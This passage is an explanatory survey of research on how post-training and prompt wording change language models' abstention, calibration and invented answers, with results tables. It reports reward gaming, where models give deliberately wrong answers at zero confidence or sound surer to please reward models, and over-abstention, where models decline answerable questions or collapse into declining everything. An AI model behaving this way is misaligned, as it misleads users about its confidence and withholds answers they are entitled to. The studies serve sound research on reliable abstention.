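Naboulsi found that post-training made models invent far more citations, but did not identify which part of the training was responsible. Post-training usually has three stages. In supervised fine-tuning the model learns to imitate example replies, in preference optimisation it learns to produce replies that raters prefer, and in reinforcement learning it learns from rewards for its own attempts. Any of these stages can make the model decline more or less often, depending on the examples and rewards the developer chooses.

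### Fine-tuning on "I don't know"

Ordinary fine-tuning examples always contain an answer, even when the model never learned the fact. Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) argued in *R-Tuning* that this teaches a model to guess. They had each model answer its training questions once, then sorted the questions by whether it got them right. In their main method, every example keeps its correct answer, followed by "I am sure" if the model had been right and "I am unsure" if it had been wrong. A variant replaces the correct answer with an expression of uncertainty if the model had been wrong.

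In ten of twelve comparisons, models trained with the main method were better than those given ordinary fine-tuning at assigning higher confidence to right answers than to wrong ones. On familiar subjects from MMLU, a multiple-choice test, LLaMA-13B scored 69 out of 100 on this measure with the main method and 52 with ordinary fine-tuning, but a model with three billion parameters gained less than one point.

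Replacing wrong answers with "I don't know" during post-training can also make a model decline questions it would have answered correctly. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, report that these false abstentions cut accuracy from 45% to 29% on TriviaQA and from 25% to 16% on Natural Questions, two sets of factual questions.

Zhu and colleagues give two reasons. Very similar questions can receive opposite labels because the model happened to get one right and the other wrong. Fine-tuning also changes what the model can answer, so a label can be out of date before training ends. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on questions it already answered well, then tested it on MMLU questions where it had given the right option a probability below 50%. That probability rose on 69% of them. Many of these rises may have been too small to change the answer,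 so 69% is probably well above the share of outdated labels. To address both problems, they drop questions on which the model improves and use "I don't know" as the label only where its answers are both mostly wrong and uncertain.

Later methods also try to handle borderline questions more carefully. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) samples several answers to each question and weights each training example by how well the model knows the fact. *Purging the Gray Zone* (2026) builds its labels from the model's internal beliefs.

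Better labels may not be enough if the model has no clear internal sign that it lacks the fact. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* trained a LLaMA model to decline 1,000 questions on which its wrong answers did not follow familiar associations. The training data also included 1,000 questions the model answered correctly. After training, the model declined 82% of new questions of the first kind. Training it to decline questions on which its errors did follow such associations, as in the Karpathy example, generalized poorly to new questions.

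The order of training matters too. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) describes models that learned both to refuse harmful requests and to decline questions they couldn't answer. Teaching safety refusal first substantially reduced correct answers and general ability, while teaching it second preserved both.

A high rate of correct abstentions is not enough to show that fine-tuning worked, because a model that declined every question would correctly decline all the unanswerable ones. In *Stick to What You Know* (2026), the model that declined most often on factual tests also correctly declined more of the unanswerable questions than any other model.

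### Preference optimisation and confidence

In one common form of preference optimisation, people choose the better of two replies, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. Developers then train the language model to produce replies that the reward model scores highly, often with an algorithm called PPO. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model on the pairs of replies.

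In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024), Leng, Huang and colleagues asked models to rate their confidence from 0 to 10 after answering multiple-choice questions. A version of Llama 3 8B used a wide range of ratings before PPO but mostly high ones afterwards, and a Tulu model showed the same change after DPO.

Leng and colleagues attached high or low confidence ratings to identical replies. Reward models consistently gave a higher score to the copy with the high rating, even when raters had rejected the reply. A model can therefore earn more reward by sounding surer without being right more often. The researchers then retrained a reward model to favour high ratings on good replies and low ratings on bad ones. Compared with ordinary PPO, training with this reward model reduced Llama 3 8B's calibration error on school maths problems by 6.4 percentage points and raised its accuracy by 2.7 points.

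The effect on token-probability confidence is less clear. In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) used three methods to train Qwen3-4B on the same data from seven tasks. GRPO, the reinforcement learning method in the table, compares several of the model's attempts at the same question and makes the better ones more likely.

| Qwen3-4B | Accuracy | Calibration error (ECE) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
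| Before further training | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

In Xie and colleagues' experiment, calibration error fell after both GRPO and DPO, and only DPO lowered the AUROC. These results only weakly support their conclusion that the two methods "degraded confidence reliability". The experiment does show that supervised fine-tuning can repair calibration afterwards. Because the starting model had already been through reinforcement learning, the effect of reinforcement learning on a model without that prior training remains untested here.

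Supervised fine-tuning makes a confidence threshold much more useful. In one test, the system looked up a document whenever the model's confidence fell below a threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions with a lookup from 25% to 31% in the starting model, because most of its confidence scores were close to 0 or 1. After fine-tuning, the same change increased the share from 2% to 84%. If a developer had used such a threshold to decide when the starting model should abstain, adjusting it would have had little effect.

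Preference optimisation may also make models worse at detecting their own mistakes. In *Forward versus Backward* (2026), a model flagged 68% of its errors before DPO and about 45% after it. But the trained models were more accurate, so their remaining errors may have been harder to detect.

Post-training can make models more willing to decline. According to *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025), instruction tuning makes models choose "Unknown" more often when it is an option, including on questions that have an answer.

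### Three kinds of reward

When a model's best answer has a 40% chance of being right, the reward determines whether reinforcement learning teaches the model to give that answer.

With a right-or-wrong reward, answering earns 0.4 on average and abstaining earns nothing, so training favours the guess, just as accuracy scoring does.

A second design gives abstaining a value r between those of a right answer (1) and a wrong one (−1). The expected reward for answering is

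p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

which is −0.2 when p is 0.4. If r is 0, abstaining is better. If r is −0.25, guessing is still slightly better. In general, the model should answer only if p is above (1 + r)/2.

A Brier-type reward instead asks the model to answer and state a confidence c. The version with a bonus for correctness pays 1 − (1 − c)² for a right answer and −c² for a wrong one, so the expected reward is

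p² − (c − p)²

The average score is highest when the model's stated confidence, c, equals its probability of being correct, p. If p is 40%, stating 40% earns 0.16 on average, while stating 90% earns −0.09. The model therefore scores best by giving its answer and stating its confidence accurately, and a user or program can then decide whether to rely on the answer.

The correctness bonus is essential. Without it, the reward at confidence c is −(1 − c)² for a right answer and −c² for a wrong one. An answer with a 40% chance of being right, given with 40% confidence, earns −0.24 on average, but a deliberately wrong answer given with a confidence of 0 earns 0. The model could therefore get the highest possible reward and be perfectly calibrated by always giving wrong answers with zero confidence.

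Tan and colleagues saw this happen when they trained Qwen 2.5 3B on two sets of maths problems and two versions of HotpotQA, a reading test. With the Brier reward alone, accuracy fell to almost zero on all four. With the correctness bonus, accuracy stayed close to its level under a right-or-wrong reward, and the model's stated confidence was much better calibrated.

They also tried keeping the bonus but doubling the Brier penalty. For an honest model, the expected reward is then p(2p − 1), which is negative whenever p is below 50%, so giving up yields a higher reward on hard questions. On the version of HotpotQA with two source passages removed, accuracy on hard questions fell from 21% under the right-or-wrong reward to 10%, and accuracy on easy questions fell from 63% to 53%. Models trained with flawed rewards like this sometimes replied "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. They may have had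 a fair chance of answering those questions correctly, even though the replies look cautious.

### Collapse into constant abstention

Rewarding a model for abstaining can also teach it to abstain on every question. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on medical exam questions with four answers and an "I don't know" option. A right answer earned 1 and a wrong one −1. The thresholds in the table follow from the formula above.

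| Reward for abstaining | Best threshold | Granite 3.3 2B abstained | Qwen3 4B abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 7% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 78% | 16% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 100% | 41% |

The test set had only about 100 questions, so small differences mean little, but the two models clearly diverge as the reward for abstaining rises. Their accuracy before training can explain why. Granite got 47% of the questions right when it had to answer, which would give an average reward of −0.06 per question, while always abstaining gives 0.3. Unless it can identify answers that are at least 65% likely to be right, it does best by always abstaining. Qwen got 67.5% right, which would give 0.35, so the reward favored answering while it learned which questions to decline. After training, it got 48% right and 10% wrong.

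The opposite failure occurs when a model almost never abstains before training. On open-ended maths problems, Granite initially said "I don't know" 0.03% of the time. After reinforcement learning with a reward of −0.25 for abstaining, the rate was zero, probably because there were almost no abstentions to reward. Jha and colleagues then added a step before reinforcement learning, based on R-Tuning, in which they fine-tuned the model on "I don't know" examples. Reinforcement learning now had a large effect, but even with a lower reward of −0.5, the model abstained on 44% of the problems and answered only 21% correctly. With a reward of 0, it abstained on 96%.

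In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) varied the penalty for mistakes instead. Their method, reinforced hesitation, awards 1 for a right answer and 0 for abstaining, and deducts a fixed penalty for a wrong answer, so Chow's rule gives the best threshold for answering. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on 80,000 logic puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie.

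With no penalty for wrong answers, the model almost never abstained and got about 15% of the puzzles wrong. Penalties of 1, 2 and 5 reduced wrong answers to below 2%. The models trained with penalties abstained on 5% to 10% of the easier puzzles and 60% to 95% of the harder ones, so they hadn't just become equally reluctant to answer every puzzle.

With a penalty of 10, the model abstained on 97% of the easier puzzles about 80 steps into training, but the rate had fallen back to 10% by step 300. With a penalty of 20, the model eventually abstained on every puzzle. At that penalty, answering is worthwhile only when the model is more than 95% confident, a level it may not have reached before it stopped answering. Once it stops, it earns no rewards for correct answers, so it has little chance to learn that it could solve some of the puzzles.

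On competition maths, training Qwen3.5-4B with a penalty for wrong answers reduced its mistakes but also its right answers. Without a penalty, it got 11.4% of the problems wrong and almost all the rest right. A penalty of 1 cut wrong answers to 6.3%, with right answers only about one point lower. A penalty of 10 cut wrong answers to 2.8%, but the model abstained on 34% of the problems and got only 63% right. Compared with no penalty, it lost about 26 points of right answers to avoid fewer than nine points of wrong ones, which makes sense only if mistakes are very harmful. Training one model to follow whichever penalty the prompt stated worked much less well than training a separate model for each penalty.

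Models can also learn to stop partway through their reasoning. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) adds an abstain action that ends the reply at once and earns a fixed reward. Raising that reward makes the model abstain more often.

### Reasoning training

Developers often use right-or-wrong rewards to train models that reason at length, because a program can easily check answers to maths and coding problems. If every training problem has an answer, the model never receives a reward for declining.

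AbstentionBench tested the result in 2025 with 20 datasets and 20 models. For three of the datasets, Kirichenko and colleagues deleted everything before the final question in maths and science problems, so that the model lacked the information it needed. Their main measure is recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstains.

AbstentionBench compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1, with the chat models they were built from, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 32B respectively. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average, and they abstained less even in maths and science, which they had been trained on. Increasing the reasoning limit of s1.1 from 512 to 4,096 tokens made it more accurate on answerable problems, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse. The written reasoning often expressed uncertainty, but the model still gave a definite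 answer, sometimes after inventing the missing information.

These two comparisons don't directly test reinforcement learning, because both reasoning models learned by imitating reasoning text from another model. Better evidence comes from Tülu 3, a model whose developers released a copy after each training stage. Supervised fine-tuning and DPO improved recall in most scenarios, although fine-tuning sharply reduced it on questions with missing context. The final stage, reinforcement learning on maths and instruction-following tasks that a program could check, lowered recall. This fits the incentive argument, but the evidence comes from one family of models. Results for OpenAI's o1 at different reasoning settings were mixed.

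The models tested on AbstentionBench are now old. Gemini 4 Argon, a reasoning model from late 2026, appears to decline about half of the questions on AA-Omniscience, even at high effort. This shows that a model can reason at length and still abstain often. It doesn't contradict Kirichenko and colleagues, since AA-Omniscience tests gaps in a model's knowledge rather than unanswerable questions.

### Changing abstention with one example

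Reasoning models often detect that a problem is unsolvable and answer it anyway, as *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) also found. They may therefore need little new knowledge to abstain properly. *AbstentionOPSD*, from November 2026, tests this by training Qwen3 models on a single problem. The problem is to find the cost of a 36-minute payphone call when the rate falls to 20 cents a minute after the sixteenth minute, but the initial rate is missing.

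The training uses two copies of the same model. The first is instructed to answer if the problem is answerable and to abstain otherwise, and its weights stay fixed. The second is given only the problem and writes 32 replies. At each token in these replies, training moves the second copy's probabilities towards those of the first. After ten such updates, the second copy should behave as if it had the instruction. The method needs neither a correct answer nor a label marking the problem as unanswerable.

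The researchers tested the models on 744 other questions in maths, history and science, 404 of them unanswerable. The "with instruction" column shows results for the original model with the instruction in its prompt.

| Model | Unanswerable, handled correctly: before | With instruction | After training | Answerable, correct: before | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 53.5% | 69.6% | 64.1% | 84.7% | 83.8% |
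| Qwen3-4B | 47.0% | 74.8% | 86.1% | 90.6% | 87.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.8% | 78.7% | 85.9% | 92.1% | 89.1% |

For the two larger models, training on one payphone problem with a missing rate worked better than the instruction or a pass through 1,120 mixed examples. False abstentions rose from zero to about 3% of answerable questions. Training on the same problem with the rate restored left the 4B model's result on unanswerable questions at 46%, so the gain depends on the missing information rather than extra practice with payphone problems.

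Training reduced how often the 4B model gave an unsupported answer after its reasoning had identified a flaw in a problem, from 43% to 4.5%. The model doesn't seem to have become better at detecting unanswerable questions. A probe fitted to the original model separated them from answerable ones equally well before and after training, with an AUROC of about 0.96.

One example is enough only because the instructed copy can already abstain. Two problems on which the copies' outputs hardly differed produced almost no improvement. The method also does little to prevent confident factual errors, since the instructed copy would make them too. Longer training increased false abstentions on hard science questions, where a gap in knowledge can look like a missing premise.

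### What the laboratories disclose

The large laboratories' stated policies favour admitting uncertainty. OpenAI's 2025 post on hallucination cites the Model Spec, the company's description of how its models should behave, which states that it is better to indicate uncertainty or ask for clarification than to give confident information that may be wrong. Anthropic's constitution for Claude also asks the model to acknowledge when it is uncertain or lacks knowledge.

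SimpleQA Verified, a test by Haas and colleagues at Google, ranks models by an F1 score that combines accuracy on all questions with accuracy on answered ones. An extra answer raises this score if its chance of being right is more than half the current score. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about 56%, so its threshold was about 28%. This rule is more tolerant of guessing than the AA-Omniscience index, which sets the threshold at 50%.

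None of this predicts how the models behave. Google's Argon guesses far less often on AA-Omniscience than GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 do. Two OpenAI models, o4-mini and gpt-5-thinking-mini, also differ widely in how often they guess on SimpleQA.

Differences in post-training could easily produce gaps of this size. In Jha and colleagues' experiment, raising the reward for abstaining from −0.25 to 0 took Granite's abstention rate from 7% to 78%. But laboratories generally keep their reward values and training examples secret, so outsiders can't tell whether Argon had a higher penalty for mistakes, more "I don't know" examples or a better internal signal of what it knows. The drop in hallucination rate from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra could have any of the same causes.

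## How prompt wording changes abstention, and whether models follow a stated threshold

Adding one sentence to a prompt can raise a model's abstention rate as much as changing the reward in training. This complicates Kalai and colleagues' proposed open rubric, in which the prompt states a confidence threshold and the model should answer only when its confidence exceeds that threshold. A model that abstains more under such a prompt may be following the threshold or only reacting to the mention of abstaining.

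### One added line outweighs the threshold

Moon separated these effects by testing four small open models (OLMo 3 7B, OLMo 2 7B, Tulu 3 8B and SmolLM3 3B), each in its supervised fine-tuning, preference-optimisation and released versions. Each of the twelve versions answered 500 short factual questions, half from TriviaQA and half from PopQA, which includes many obscure subjects. The prompt gave either no rule or Kalai and colleagues' rule at a threshold of 50%, 75% or 90%. At 75%, the rule instructs the model to abstain if its probability of being correct is below 75%, and states that abstaining earns 75% of the score for a right answer. Moon ran every condition with and without the added line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'."

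At the 75% threshold, this line raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With the line, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points. Without the line, the same increase lowered abstention by 5.5 points, although the rule requires abstention to rise. The table gives abstention rates for the four released versions, the average of all twelve, and four other open models.

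| Model | No rule | 50% | 90% | No rule, with line | 50%, with line | 90%, with line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 12% | 80% | 68% | 58% | 97% | 98% |
| Tulu 3 8B | 2% | 8% | 3% | 23% | 82% | 78% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 1% | 5% | 5% | 81% | 95% | 94% |
| SmolLM3 3B | 5% | 12% | 8% | 48% | 92% | 94% |
| Average of the twelve | 4% | 24% | 19% | 54% | 93% | 92% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 10% | 53% | 59% | 53% | 88% | 92% |
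| Phi-4 14B | 6% | 17% | 14% | 18% | 38% | 41% |
| Qwen3 14B | 7% | 19% | 19% | 42% | 63% | 66% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 6% | 40% | 37% | 90% | 97% | 98% |

The limited room above a 93% abstention rate can't fully explain why the higher threshold had little effect. Four other open models, including Phi-4 and Qwen3 14B, abstained on only 38% to 66% of the questions when the prompt included the line, and the higher threshold added at most 3.4 points.

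Other wording changes also affected abstention more than the threshold did. With the threshold at 75%, the models abstained 24% of the time when the rule was stated as point penalties, and 35% and 10% of the time with two paraphrases. When told to say "I don't know" if they didn't know the answer, with no threshold, they abstained 55% of the time. Asking for a reply of a few words lowered the rate to 9%, so the added line doesn't work merely by making replies short.

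Large commercial models can be just as sensitive to a simple instruction, and their responses to it differ widely. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) told three models to say "I don't know" if they truly didn't know the answer to a PopQA question. All three answered almost every question without the instruction. With it, the share of questions answered fell from 97% to 29% for GPT-5 mini, from nearly 100% to 70% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and from 96% to 0.2% for Llama 3 8B. GPT-5 mini withheld more than half of the answers it would have got right. Llama 3 8B withheld nearly all its answers, although about a third had been right without the instruction.

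### Adding an option to abstain

Offering "Unknown" as an answer can itself prompt models to abstain. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4 nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on logic puzzles that asked whether a conclusion was true or false given some premises. Every puzzle had a definite answer. With only "true" and "false" as options, the models got 79% right on average. When the researchers added "Unknown" as a third option, the models chose it on 35% of the puzzles and their accuracy fell to 60%.

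The name of the abstention option hardly affects how often models choose it. Replacing "Unknown" with "Triangular" or "Cerulean" changed abstention rates by at most 6.2 points, and in one reply a model described "Cerulean" as "a placeholder for uncertainty". Moving the option within the list changed the rates by at most 4.1 points.

When the researchers removed the option to abstain and repeated the puzzles that the models had declined, the models got about 66% right. The study concludes that these abstentions reflect a bias rather than an inability to answer. They weren't arbitrary, though, because 66% is well below the 79% that the models scored on all puzzles without the option. With it, accuracy on answered puzzles rose to about 91%. On these figures, the option reduced right answers by about 20 percentage points and wrong answers by about 15, which is worthwhile if the penalty for a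 wrong answer is more than about 1.3 times the reward for a right one. The prompt didn't state a penalty, so the models couldn't determine whether abstaining would improve their score.

The same option had little effect on four-option exam questions, where the models chose it between 0.2% and 7.4% of the time. Difficulty doesn't explain this difference. GPT-5.4 nano got 84% of one set of logic puzzles right and then chose "Unknown" on 22% of them, but it got only 51% right on LogiQA, an exam-style reasoning test, and chose "Unknown" on 6%. Relabelling the puzzle options as A, B and C also had little effect. The reason may be that "unknown" is a natural answer in a logic puzzle, where the premises may not settle the conclusion, while an exam question normally has its answer among the options.

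An explicit option to abstain is more useful when the right answer is missing. Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* with a method they call answer pooling. They took five questions about the same passage, put all 20 answer options into one list, and asked the model to match each question to an option. They deleted the right answers to two questions and told the model to write "none" if an answer was missing.

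They compared this with two versions that showed the model one question at a time. One also let the model write "none", and the other listed "None of these answers is correct" among the options. The table gives results for seven of the eleven text models on QuALITY, a reading comprehension test with long passages.

| Model | Unanswerable, answered anyway: pooled | One question, permission | One question, printed "none" | Answerable, declined: pooled | One question, printed "none" |
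|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 17% | 12% | 10% | 20% | 18% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 28% | 17% | 12% | 14% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 70% | 30% | 24% | 5% | 16% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 92% | 58% | 55% | 2% | 9% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88% | 57% | 44% | 3% | 13% |
| Qwen3 32B | 99% | 78% | 52% | 0% | 11% |
| Qwen3 8B | 100% | 98% | 46% | 0% | 19% |

The printed option reduced false answers in all eleven models and raised false abstentions in ten, compared with pooling. Some of that difference comes from handling one question at a time instead of five. Comparing the two single-question columns better isolates the effect of the printed option, which ranges from two points for Gemini 3.8 Flash to 52 for Qwen3 8B.

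The format can also change how models rank against each other. On RACE, a set of school reading tests, Qwen2.5 7B answered 93% of the unanswerable questions in the pooled format, the third-highest rate of the eleven models, but 19% with a printed "none", the fourth-lowest.

Eltahir and colleagues also gave pooled medical questions with images to nine vision-language models, which answered 96% to 100% of the questions whose right answer was missing. Qwen3 8B did equally badly on pooled text questions but much better with a printed option. The vision models might also do better with one, but the paper reports no such results, so their rates apply only to the pooled format.

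### Rewards, penalties and confidence ratings

Instead of stating a threshold, a prompt can list the points for each outcome. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses L and an abstention earns r, answering is better when the probability of being right is above

(L + r) / (1 + L)

Zong and colleagues tried a range of values with GPT-5 mini on the 14,267 questions in PopQA. They also prompted the model to give a numerical confidence and, whenever it abstained, a best guess, which showed whether it would have been right.

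| Wrong answer | Abstention | Best threshold | Abstention rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | not mentioned | 0% | 12% |
| 0 | +0.2 | 20% | 23% |
| 0 | +0.8 | 80% | 26% |
| −1 | not mentioned | 50% | 15% |
| −1 | +0.2 | 60% | 31% |
| −1 | +0.8 | 90% | 35% |

Offering 0.2 points for abstaining raised the abstention rate by 11 or 16 points, depending on the penalty. Quadrupling the reward raised it by only three or four more points, although the best confidence threshold for answering rose by 60 or 30 points. The model responded far more to whether there was a reward than to its size. Moon suggests that this is why Zong and colleagues found that rewards had a strong effect, while the threshold in Kalai and colleagues' rule, which is also the reward for abstaining, had almost none.

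Extreme point values confirm how little the scoring arithmetic affects abstention. With 0.4 points for abstaining, raising the penalty for a wrong answer from 1 to 100 moves the best confidence threshold for answering from 70% to 99.4%. GPT-5 mini withheld 48% of its would-be wrong answers at the lower penalty and 47% at the higher one. When the researchers offered 40 points for abstaining and only 1 for a right answer, the model should always have abstained. It withheld 78% of its would-be wrong answers but still gave 68% of the answers it would have got right.

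General advice had a larger effect than most changes to the payoffs. Zong and colleagues added five principles to the prompt, such as telling the truth and making no assumptions without evidence. With a penalty of 1 and a reward of 0.4, the principles raised abstention from 31% to 44%, although none of them mentions points or thresholds.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, found an even weaker response to penalties. They gave ten models, including Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, questions from Humanity's Last Exam, GPQA and the school maths test GSM8K. The stated penalty for a wrong answer ranged from 0.1 to 100, which corresponds to confidence thresholds from 9% to 99%. The models answered nearly every question across this range. Their stated confidence barely changed either, so rising confidence doesn't explain why they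 kept answering.

Asking a model to rate its confidence is one possible remedy, but the results are mixed. In Wang and colleagues' study, telling models to use their stated confidence to decide whether to answer made almost no difference. Zong and colleagues found that asking GPT-5 mini for a confidence figure made it answer more often. Removing that request from the full prompt raised abstention from 44% to 75%. The share of wrong answers among the answers it gave fell from 36% to 26%, but the model also withheld many more correct answers.

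Breaking the decision into steps may work better than asking for a rating alone. Moon describes experiments by Wu and colleagues (2025) in which frontier models made better choices when they answered, estimated their confidence and calculated the expected score in separate steps.

### Where the decision goes wrong

A model that follows a threshold has to estimate its chance of being right and compare that estimate with the number in the prompt. Moon tested these abilities separately.

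If a model is 80% confident in an answer, it should give the answer at thresholds of 50% and 75% and abstain at 90%, 95% and 99%. Whatever its confidence, it should never decline a question at one threshold but answer it at a higher one, so this error can be detected without measuring confidence. Without the added line, the twelve versions made this error on an average of 13.5% of the questions, ranging from 1.4% for an early version of OLMo 2 to 40.1% for the released OLMo 3.

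A model with a fixed level of confidence that applied the threshold consistently would not produce these reversals. How often they occur isn't exactly the rate at which the model fails to follow the threshold, since the rule might change the model's confidence and some decisions may vary at random. A model can also show no reversals without following the threshold, for instance by answering every question.

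With the added line, reversals fell to between 0.2% and 7.6% of the questions. The models may have been consistent but far too pessimistic. OLMo 3 declined 483 of 500 questions at the 50% threshold, which would follow the instruction if it gave each of those answers less than a 50% chance of being right. When the prompt forbade abstention, it got 32% of them right.

Moon's prompt showed the model its own answer to one of 50 questions and stated the probability that the answer was correct, so the model did not have to estimate it. The prompt then asked whether to give the answer or abstain. Moon measured how much the threshold affected this choice. The average score was 0.04, where 0 means the model ignored the threshold and 1 means it applied the threshold exactly.

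When the stated threshold rose from 50% to 90%, the released OLMo 3 adjusted in the right direction but not far enough. The supplied probability at which it was equally likely to answer or abstain rose from 55% to 68%. For the released Tulu 3, that probability fell from an estimated 11% to 5%. The decisions of Tulu 3 and SmolLM3 also depended about as much on their own judgement of the answer as on the supplied probability, so for these two models the test doesn't fully isolate how they compare that probability with the threshold.

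When the prompt described an unspecified quiz question instead of showing a real one, the average response rose to 0.18, and the Tulu 3 versions ranged from 0.30 to 0.51. Some models can therefore partly apply the rule in the abstract, but mostly fail to apply it when they have an actual answer to consider.

Overconfidence from training is another possible cause of the poor decisions, but its growth on multiple-choice questions can't explain them on its own. Preference optimisation widened the gap between confidence and accuracy on these questions by 9.3 points on average, yet scores under the stated 75% threshold improved at that stage in all four model families.

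The models may also choose the wrong questions to decline. To test this, Moon used P(True), the model's probability that its own answer is correct, to select the same number of questions to decline. Without the added line, the models' own choices gave up an average of 6.8 more right answers per 100 abstentions than selection by P(True). This result is fragile, because the difference ranged from 29 fewer to 19 more across the twelve versions, and the average fell to 1.3 under one check for answers that changed between prompts.

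With the added line, the models answered only 7% to 9% of the questions. Choosing the same number of questions by P(True) would have raised accuracy by two to four points, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. At the 50% threshold, the models were right on 82% of the questions they attempted, so their main mistake was answering too few.

### Larger models

Some larger models abstain more when the stated threshold is higher. GPT-4o did so in Kumaran and colleagues' experiment, although Moon notes that it already abstained on 47% of the questions at a threshold of 10%. The four frontier models that Kalai and colleagues tested on SimpleQA did so too.

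The wording of the rule can't explain why those frontier models behaved differently from Moon's small ones. Moon gave the four released versions the same rule on 200 questions from SimpleQA Verified, and none abstained detectably more at a 90% threshold than at 75%. A model also doesn't need a list of answer options to respond to the threshold, since SimpleQA asks for free answers. The questions and graders differed, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that something about the frontier models matters.

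Model size is one possible explanation, and Moon tested it with models of up to 32 billion parameters. In three model families, the larger version made more use of a supplied probability. Qwen3 14B scored 0.46 on this measure and Phi-4 scored 0.31, both far above the small models' average. But with the added line, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% increased their own abstention by only 3.4 and 2.6 points. OLMo 2 32B scored better than a model that always abstained, but its abstention rate fell slightly as the threshold rose, so its good score must have come from greater knowledge or a better choice of which questions to answer.

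Reasoning before answering doesn't reliably help either. OLMo 3 Think abstained on 35 of 100 questions at a 75% threshold and 38 at 90%, a difference well within chance. The reasoning versions of DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-Next that Wang and colleagues tested also failed to adapt to the penalty.

Wang and colleagues' results show that being large isn't enough to make a model abstain more when mistakes are penalized more heavily. DeepSeek-V3 responded to stated thresholds in Kumaran and colleagues' study, but its successor V3.2 barely responded to penalties in Wang and colleagues'. Kumaran and colleagues gave the threshold as a percentage and listed possible answers to factual questions. Wang and colleagues gave a penalty, so a model had to work out that losing 10 points for a mistake means a threshold of 91%, and their questions mostly required reasoning. Either the wording of the threshold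 or the type of question could explain the different results, and neither study tests them separately. Moon compared percentages with point penalties, but only in small models, and neither wording made the released OLMo 3 abstain more as the threshold or penalty rose.

### Training a model to follow the threshold

Training might teach models to follow a threshold if they don't do so when told to. Moon fine-tuned the released OLMo 3 on 2,276 TriviaQA questions with the threshold rule set at 50% and 90%. Moon adjusted the model's P(True) to match its actual accuracy. At each threshold, the training reply was an answer if the adjusted P(True) was above the threshold, and "I don't know" otherwise.

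The trained model answered 31% of test questions at the 50% threshold. Lowering the threshold to 30%, which wasn't in the training data, should have made it answer more, but it answered only 17%. At 75% it answered 1%, but this rose to more than 90% when Moon added a request to keep the reply to a few words. The model had apparently learned to associate abstaining with a particular prompt.

Training at four thresholds instead of two worked better. At thresholds of 30%, 50% and 75%, the model answered 64%, 27% and 5% of the questions, with almost no reversals. It still failed a test Moon had fixed in advance, mainly because its decisions at untrained thresholds didn't match the training rule closely enough. The request for a short reply again made it answer 93% of the questions at the 75% threshold. This version also had more training examples, and Moon trained it only once, so the extra thresholds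 may not account for all of the improvement.

Moon also tried training OLMo 3 to state better confidence figures. Two of the three resulting models gave nearly every answer a confidence of 29%, so their figures were useless for deciding which questions to decline.

The failures don't rule out training in general. After training with the original two thresholds, Qwen2.5 7B scored higher than it would have by always abstaining at the 75% threshold, which wasn't used in training. It hadn't done so before training. One reason may be that 29% of its training questions called for an answer at the 90% threshold, compared with 3% for OLMo 3, whose training examples at that threshold were therefore nearly all abstentions. Mohamadi and colleagues also had limited success when they trained one model for every penalty.

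### Applying the threshold outside the model

A developer can also have the model answer every question and use a separate program to withhold any answer whose confidence figure falls below the threshold. Raising the threshold then cannot increase the share of questions answered, but the decisions are only as good as the confidence figures.

Wang and colleagues applied this method to the confidence that their ten models stated in words. On Humanity's Last Exam, with penalties of 10 or more, the method raised every model's score. On a scale adjusted for penalty size, Gemini 3 Flash rose from −0.52 to −0.17 and GPT-5 nano from −0.69 to just below zero. But all ten models still scored below zero, so each would have done better by never answering. Gemini 3 Flash stated an average confidence of 89% and had a calibration error of about 50 points, so many of its wrong answers passed even a strict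 threshold.

Applying a confidence threshold outside the model does not always lead to fewer wrong answers than a well-written prompt. Zong and colleagues compared the two methods when both answered the same share of questions. For GPT-5 mini, 32% of the answers were wrong with a threshold on stated confidence and 36% with their full prompt. For Llama 3 8B, 57% were wrong with the threshold and 52% with the prompt.

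Moon used P(True) instead, first converting it into a probability using answers already marked right or wrong. The table compares this method with the "I abstain" line on the same 500 questions, with results averaged over the twelve small models.

| Threshold | Answered: "I abstain" line | Answered: outside threshold | Accuracy on answered questions: "I abstain" line | Accuracy on answered questions: outside threshold |
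|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | 46% | 82% | 71% |
| 75% | 9% | 17% | 84% | 82% |
| 90% | 8% | 4% | 81% | 89% |

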